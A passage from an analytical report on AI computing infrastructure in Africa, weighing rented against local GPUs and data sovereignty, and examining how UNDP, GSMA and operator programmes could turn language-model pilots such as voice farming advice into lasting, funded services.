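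Manouan and colleagues recommend combining rented and local machines in stages. African countries would rent for the first six months so that developers can start immediately. Over the next one to three years, they could begin building modular data centres powered by renewable energy. In the long run, they would share machines across borders, as 36 European countries do through a joint programme with a budget of around €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. An African equivalent would cost about 17% of the continent's planned $60 billion AI fund.

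The middle stage is the least convincing. Manouan and colleagues themselves note that customers who commit to a cloud provider for one to three years typically get 30% to 60% off, which makes renting even cheaper over that same period. They also consider buying hard to justify without a solid business plan, particularly in countries that still lack basic healthcare. The stronger reasons to build during that period are mostly unrelated to price.

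### The case for sovereign compute

UNDP argues that local infrastructure is a matter of economic independence, because countries that don't own the foundations of AI will "continually pay rent" to those that do. This is a weak argument for buying GPUs, since renting is often cheaper and most of the buyer's money still goes to Nvidia. Control over data is a better reason. Courts, hospitals and tax offices hold records that a government may not want under foreign law, and using machines in its own country can keep the records there.

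The machine's owner matters as well as its location. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor*, points out that an American law lets the authorities demand data from American companies wherever their servers are. Storing data in Microsoft's South African data centres can therefore satisfy a rule that it must stay in the country, but American authorities could still demand it. A government that wants to keep data in the country and out of their reach would need a local company or its own equipment.

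Local machines can also keep working when undersea cables fail. Africa depends on a handful of these cables, according to the GSMA. A break would cut users off from a service whose GPUs are in Frankfurt, while a service hosted in their own city could continue. GPUs in another African country give less protection, because much of the traffic between African countries passes through other continents. A cable break usually only delays training.

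UNU's *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* adds skilled jobs in construction, engineering and computing to the case for building in Africa. There may not be many of these jobs, since a finished data centre needs few people, but the skills could be valuable. Somebody who has kept a GPU server running through power cuts can do the same for the computers in a bank or a hospital.

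Local suppliers can also charge in local currency. TechTrendsKE's *From Blueprint to Build* (2026) lists this among the advantages of ABQ Cloud, a locally owned service. Paying in local currency makes budgeting easier and avoids the problem of international bank cards. But the provider still buys its GPUs in dollars, so after a devaluation it has to raise its prices or take the loss. Customers have some protection until their contract ends, but they will probably pay more when they renew it.

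Customers who rent computing power leave most of the hardware problems to the provider. They can switch to a newer chip when one arrives and stop paying when a project ends, and they don't have to buy diesel for a generator. Nvidia went through three generations of data-centre chips in about five years, and CIO Africa warns that African buyers could spend years paying for the wrong one. Large sites also compete with other users for electricity. Rwanda can generate about 406 megawatts, allAfrica reports, so a 100-megawatt AI data centre would take roughly a quarter of the country's capacity. An expert quoted there recommends building small sites next to geothermal or solar plants to avoid a long wait for the grid to expand. These sites would still need a fibre connection and someone nearby who can repair a server.

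### Local ownership of foreign technology

Even a publicly owned data centre in Nairobi would depend on American chips, and on Nvidia's software to run them. Vota describes an extreme case of foreign control. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic complied by switching the model off worldwide, and African services built on it lost access without notice.

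Owning GPUs would not have helped the team, because the model was available only through Anthropic. With a downloaded open model, the team could have kept working even on rented machines, because it could copy the model to another provider if the owner cut it off. Vota therefore wants African countries to own small open models, language data and tests, and to rent the most advanced systems on terms that let them leave. Lelapa AI already works partly in this way. It trained its own small model, InkubaLM, for five African languages and rents GPUs overseas when demand in Silicon Valley is low.

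The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, puts more weight on hardware. It argues that AI sovereignty will be hard to sustain without infrastructure that supports home-grown AI and control over data. The argument is persuasive for a health ministry that can't send its records anywhere else, but less so for a team fine-tuning a Swahili model on public text, which would lose little if it had to change providers.

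Owning GPUs delays the effect of a foreign decision to cut off access. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, but a GPU in Nairobi keeps working after the United States stops further exports. The owner runs into trouble later, when a part fails or the chips become too old for new software. That could give a ministry a year or more to find another supplier, which may justify buying a few expensive GPUs for services that must keep running. Most pilot projects could get similar protection much more cheaply by keeping their own copies of the model and data and testing them on a second provider's machines.

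## How a pilot could become a lasting service

Suppose a team at a Nigerian UniPod has fine-tuned an open model to answer farmers' questions in Hausa over the telephone. To last, the project has to become a priority pilot, prove useful in a trial, reach the public through a mobile operator, and find someone to pay when the donated GPU time runs out. The October agreement offers help with the last three stages in general terms, and other programmes show more clearly what all four involve.

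### Getting selected

The team can't apply yet, because UNDP and the GSMA have not published criteria or a deadline. The GSMA already runs an Innovation Fund that gives grants to start-ups in low- and middle-income countries. It checks that applicants are eligible, then scores them against set criteria (GSMA, 2025). According to the GSMA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the fund excludes projects that don't use mobile technology, have no clear path to commercial sustainability, or are too similar to competitors' products.

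The rule on competitors could be a problem for the Hausa team. Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company that has received a GSMA grant, already runs a toll-free line that gives farmers AI-generated advice in English, Yoruba and Hausa, according to GSMA's *De-risking innovation in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. A selection panel might reasonably prefer to give the GPU-hours to Crop2Cash. The students' service would need to work better in Hausa, or offer knowledge of crops that the existing service handles badly.

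The GSMA's 2026 fund for green technology is stricter. Applicants need revenue, active users and at least 25% matching money, according to BusinessGhana's *GSMA Launches Innovation Fund to Accelerate Green Transition Through Mobile Technology* (2026). Few student projects would qualify. Two weeks on one GPU costs only about $1,000, so it would make sense to give students small amounts of GPU time with few conditions and save the large allocations for teams that already have a likely buyer.

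An open competition would also favour countries with many start-ups. Five African countries produced nearly half of the 625 applications to the GSMA's AI fund, and Kenya alone produced 136, according to GSMA's *Unlocking Opportunities*. Teams at UNDP's UniPods in countries like Lesotho and South Sudan might need reserved places.

### Running a trial

The best-documented African trial of this kind is by Viamo, a social enterprise that runs telephone information lines with mobile operators. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) describes Viamo's service in Zambia, where MTN customers dial 667 and press keys to choose recorded messages. The GSMA published the case study and has funded Viamo, so it is not a neutral source.

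In May 2023, Viamo began letting selected callers ask their own questions aloud. One program turned the speech into text, OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote an answer, and another program read it out. In the first 20 weeks, these callers made 25 calls each on average, up from 5 in the 20 weeks before. Viamo had picked frequent callers who preferred English, so the increase would probably be smaller among ordinary callers.

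Viamo opened the feature to everyone on the line in November 2024, 18 months after the trial began. The whole line, including the recorded messages, averaged 50,000 to 70,000 monthly users that year. Three million people had called it at least once since 2015, so total callers are a poor guide to regular use. The AI feature worked only in English, the first language of about 2% of Zambians. Better African-language models could make a large difference.

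It takes at least one growing season to find out whether a farming service's advice helps. Safaricom, Kenya's largest operator, and the charity Opportunity International timed their FarmerAI pilot to the potato crop and aimed to enrol 800 to 1,000 farmers, according to Developing Telecoms' *Enterprise Ecosystems*. UNDP's Compute Accelerator ran for six months, which might cover one season but would leave little time to correct the model and try again.

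Rapid growth in users does not show whether a service works. By June 2026, FarmerChat, an AI adviser from the non-profit Digital Green, had reached more than 1.6 million farmers in India, Brazil and four African countries and given them over 8 million answers, or about five per farmer, according to Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale*. Digital Green also reports that 70% of active users apply the advice within 30 days, but this figure excludes those who tried the service and stopped.

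60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025), a survey of 450 Kenyan users, warns that registrations and downloads don't capture farmers' experience. A randomised trial in Kenya, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025), should give better evidence on harvests and income. It started in September 2025 and is due to end in March 2027. Few pilots could afford such a trial, but the Hausa team could at least have half of its volunteers start a season later and compare the two groups.

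FarmerChat and Viamo's service both use OpenAI's models, so neither had to wait for a GPU of its own. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small OpenAI model to keep costs down. The Hausa team could also test demand with OpenAI's models and ask UNDP for compute only if its own model gave better answers or cost less.

### What an operator can add

An app would not reach most of the farmers. Only 28% of Africans use mobile internet, while another 63% have coverage but do not use it, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026). A voice line works on the simplest phone, because the phone only carries sound and a server does the computing. Text messages suit short answers, which a farmer can keep and show to a neighbour.

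The operator controls the short number that people dial, decides whether the call is free, and can advertise the service to its subscribers. Bakhabar Kisan, a farming service in Pakistan, grew from about 251,000 users to 3.3 million after it joined the operator Zong in 2023. The GSMA attributes this growth to the partnership. Access to Zong's subscribers probably helped a great deal, but the service might have grown anyway.

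Operators can also collect payments, either by deducting small sums from a caller's prepaid credit or through mobile money. MTN had 70.8 million monthly mobile-money users in mid-2026 (MTN Group, 2026), and Safaricom lets outside developers build M-Pesa payments into their own services. In Ethiopia, agents of the farm-services company Lersha opened mobile-money accounts for farmers with Ethio Telecom. Lersha and Ethio Telecom then planned to offer loans and insurance to 58,000 farmers. Income from such services could support free advice, but an adviser that earns money from loans has a reason to recommend them.

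Some operators could also host the model in their own data centres, though the October agreement does not require them to. A service that depends on one company's short number and servers is hard to move to another. Viamo's 667 line, for example, is for MTN customers, so reaching everyone else in Zambia would take further deals.

The GSMA's 2026 findings suggest that operators mostly use AI to run their own businesses. The most active areas include predicting equipment faults, managing network traffic and answering customers. Airtel Uganda uses AI to flag fraudulent text messages, and MTN South Africa uses mobile-money records to judge who can afford a phone on instalments. The main exception in the report is Orange Maroc, which offers AI agents to other companies.

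This makes customer service the easiest thing to sell to an operator. If the team's model understands Hausa speech, MTN might pay for it to handle questions about bills, and that income could keep the farming line open. Operators seem willing to work with outsiders. Partnerships with technology companies were the most common change they had made to their business strategy in three years, and 79% of those the GSMA surveyed wanted to become "digital transformation" partners for businesses. This general interest is still far from a contract with a student start-up.

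### Paying after the donated compute runs out

The partners have promised to identify pathways to sustainability, but not to pay for a lasting service. Viamo spreads its costs among several payers. MTN customers in Zambia get ten free calls a month, after which MTN charges them a small amount per call and also charges Viamo a fee. Much of Viamo's income comes from governments, aid organisations and companies that pay for surveys and information campaigns.

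Funding the service from callers' payments alone would be difficult. A Nigerian user told TechCentral that as little as ₦10, about two-thirds of a US cent, was enough to ask Viamo's AI lots of questions. Renting one H100 all year costs about $26,000 at the lowest prices, so the Hausa team would need around four million payments of ₦10 to cover it, and more once the operator took its share.

At a large scale, the phone calls could cost far more than the computing. Suppose each farmer makes a five-minute call every day and the operator charges one US cent a minute. The calls would cost about $18 per farmer per year, while inference on a busy machine would cost about 25 cents by the earlier estimate. Speech recognition and a synthetic voice would add to the computing cost, but even at ten times 25 cents, it would be much less than the cost of the calls. An operator that waived its call charges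 could therefore help a popular voice service more than UNDP could by donating GPUs.

A government may be a better customer than the farmers. In Kenya, a consortium led by Safaricom is building a national health information system, which had registered over 18.7 million people by early 2025. A start-up could supply one part of a project like this, such as a voice service in local languages. But governments often pay late, and a small company could run out of cash while it waits.

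The team should settle who will pay before the public launch, while it can still keep the service small. UNDP could help by reducing its support in steps, for example by covering the whole GPU bill for six months and half of it for the next six. A client that won't pay the other half is unlikely to pay the whole bill later.

### Running the model on the phone

Some services can avoid paying for servers to run their models by using edge computing, in this case running the model on the user's phone. The developers still need GPUs for training, but each new user supplies the hardware for inference. The service also works without a signal, and private recordings can stay on the phone.

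A phone's memory limits the size of the AI model it can run. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 gigabytes even when its developers compress each parameter to 4 bits, and many cheap phones have no more than that in total. A 1-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs only half a gigabyte. Memory also limits speed, because the phone has to read all the parameters from memory for every token it produces. If the memory can deliver 10 gigabytes a second, the small model could produce up to 20 tokens a second and the large one only two or three, which is too slow for conversation.

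Phones are therefore best at narrow jobs, such as recognising a fixed set of spoken commands or spotting disease in a photograph of a leaf. Three companies in the GSMA's AI fund are working on phone tools of this kind that would run offline. ToumAI plans to compress language models for Moroccan dialects to run on budget phones, DeepEcho is building an app to help midwives with ultrasound scans, and Impactbyte is making a tutor for Indonesian schoolchildren. The GSMA describes these as plans and gives no test results.

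Edge computing can't help people with basic phones, and it is a poor fit for questions that need a large model or today's market prices. Smartphones made up only half of the connections on Safaricom's network in May 2025. According to the GSMA, an entry-level internet phone costs 24% of an average month's income in sub-Saharan Africa. ITWeb puts the cost of a smartphone at 64% of income for the poorest 40% of Africans. Pham reports in *GSMA warns rising smartphone costs could widen global AI divide* that component prices are also rising.

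Cheaper phones won't necessarily solve this. Ethio Telecom sells 4G phones from about $17, but it keeps the price down by giving them little memory and storing data on remote servers. Edge computing needs more memory on the phone itself. The GSMA is preparing trials of low-cost 4G phones in six African countries, and developers there should check how much memory the phones have before planning an offline service.

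Viamo calls its service "Offline Voice AI" because callers don't need the internet, but the AI runs on distant servers, and callers can't reach it if the phone network fails. The Hausa line would work the same way. If some of its farmers had smartphones, the team could put a small model on their phones to answer common questions and keep the server for the rest.

### The GSMA Innovation Fund

The GSMA's record with AI start-ups is short. It opened the Innovation Fund for Impactful AI in January 2025 with British government money. The fund offers grants of £100,000 to £250,000 over 15 to 18 months, plus help with business plans, investors and operators, according to ITWeb Africa's *GSMA launches fund to accelerate Africa’s AI agenda*. The smallest grant, about $130,000, would rent one H100 for around five years at $3 an hour, though most of the money will presumably go on salaries and product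 development.

TechAfrica News (2025) reported the first grantees in November. The GSMA has named eight companies so far, five of them African: Kola Market and Metaschool AI in Ghana, ToumAI and DeepEcho in Morocco, and Cherehani Labs in Kenya. Kola Market uses WhatsApp, text messages and voice to help small shops decide what to stock. Metaschool AI is extending its exam tutoring to basic phones. Cherehani Labs uses AI to interpret tests on dairy cattle.

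The GSMA has not published user numbers, income or survival rates for this group. If the 18 months began in November 2025, the grants will end around May 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the fund has succeeded.

Between 2020 and 2025, the wider Innovation Fund gave £12 million to 65 start-ups. The GSMA reports that grantees in the first seven rounds raised £71.1 million, or £7.60 for every pound of grant. This is encouraging, but the GSMA chose companies with good prospects, and some would have found investors without its support. A few large deals could also account for most of the total.

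The GSMA also reports that 40% of grantees were "actively scaling" in 2024. The others may include steady small businesses and services still in development, as well as failures. The fund follows grantees for only 18 months after their funding ends, so these figures can't show how many services last five years.

A later round gave seven former grantees up to £100,000 each for ten months. All seven gained users and revenue, and four raised more than £4 million between them, according to GSMA's *Driving Scale*. These companies were still operating after an earlier grant, so new pilots are likely to do less well. The GSMA also found that user growth meant little unless people kept using the service, which is a good reason to ask the priority pilots for monthly active users.

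The GSMA's help may have stopped too early. VC4A's *How strategic backing accelerates startup growth* (2026) reports that, in a group of 31 companies, the GSMA gave 80% of its technical assistance during the grant and 17% afterwards. An AI service has to pay its own GPU bill just after the grant ends. The GSMA seems aware of the problem, and its *Beyond the grant* describes what happens after the money ends as often the harder question.

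### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The largest potential source of later finance is AI 10 Billion, which UNDP and the African Development Bank launched in February 2026 with a target of $1 billion a year for ten years. UNDP plans to reach twenty countries by the end of 2027, but it does not name the first five in its October announcement.

In each country, the partners intend to study where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for investment, and then bring investors and governments together. UNDP writes that the capital "already exists" among governments, development banks and private investors, and needs a shared focus. The $10 billion is therefore only a target, and the October announcement gives no sum that the bank, UNDP or an investor has committed. Tanner's *AfDB and UNDP start deploying US$10b AI initiative for Africa* describes the initiative as entering its "deployment phase",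 but this does not mean that $10 billion is ready to spend.

The promise about jobs is also vague. At the February launch, the partners spoke of creating jobs for young people and women, according to Onyeagoro (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Launch $10 Billion Initiative to Drive AI Adoption*. In October they said the initiative "can contribute to" 25 million jobs. The $10 billion comes to $400 per job, which is far too little to create most jobs directly, so the figure must depend on AI raising productivity across the economy. The phrase "contribute to" also leaves unclear how many of the jobs would have existed anyway. Both announcements mention a $1 trillion increase in Africa's GDP by 2035, which the bank projects for AI adoption as a whole.

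The initiative could suit the Hausa project, since UNDP's first example of a practical result is voice advice for farmers in their own languages. But the project may be too small for development banks, which usually prefer large investments. A service with a million users might need only $250,000 a year for inference. A ministry could solve this by including the service in a larger farming programme.

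No public announcement or press coverage connects AI 10 Billion to the GSMA agreement, except that UNDP's October page links to its GSMA announcement as related reading. A priority pilot would have to apply for AI 10 Billion money separately, once there is a way to apply.

### Objections to the approach

A partnership without a public budget is easy to announce, and nobody can measure what it failed to deliver. The GSMA publishes large sums when it has them, such as the £37.3 million in its renewed agreement with the British government. The compute commitment needs money because somebody has to pay for the GPUs. In the partners' defence, some other useful help costs very little. The Innovation Fund has arranged more than 30 partnerships with operators since 2023, and an introduction to the right manager at MTN could be worth more to a start-up than a month of GPU time.

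Critics of pilot projects also point out that many end when their grants run out. Viamo's clients and funders included USAID, the American aid agency. Pham's *USAID’s exit leaves a gap in the drive for meaningful connectivity* describes the gap that the agency's closure has left in work to get people online. Viamo worked in 25 countries in 2024 and now reports 20 active platforms. The two counts may not be comparable, and lost funding may not be the reason for any decline.

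Ending a pilot is not always bad. A trial that costs $20,000 and finds that farmers don't want the service saves somebody a much larger sum. A pilot is wasted when people want the service but nobody has arranged to pay for it. Viamo's Zambian line has run since 2015 with several sources of income, so a service of this kind can outlast individual grants.

The number of overlapping programmes is a more practical worry. A Kenyan language start-up might deal with the GSMA's operator collaboration, ATLAS Umoja AI, the AI Hub, AI 10 Billion and now the October partnership. UNDP also launched an accelerator for digital public infrastructure in June (UNDP, 2026). Each may require its own application and reports, and several could count the same start-up as a success.

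These programmes don't all do the same job, so a start-up could in principle train a model through the AI Hub, find an operator through the GSMA and look for investment through AI 10 Billion. For that to work, the programmes would need to pass projects on to each other. A shared application form and a public list showing which programme paid for what would be cheap ways to start.

Operators also have a commercial interest in which services get chosen. Pham reports in *GSMA re-elects Airtel's Gopal Vittal as chair* that the GSMA's chair is a senior executive of Bharti Airtel and that its deputy chairs run MTN and Vodafone. GSMA's *AI Monetisation Models* (2026) lists renting out GPUs among the ways operators could earn money from AI. Operators might favour pilots that would later rent their GPUs or increase phone use over a tool that helped customers find a cheaper tariff.

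Some of this self-interest is useful, because an operator that earns nothing from a service has little reason to keep it running. The risk is greatest if operators choose the pilots in private and then demand exclusive rights. UNDP could reduce that risk by publishing the selection criteria and giving people outside the industry a say in the choice. It could also require that each start-up be free to move its model and data to another operator.
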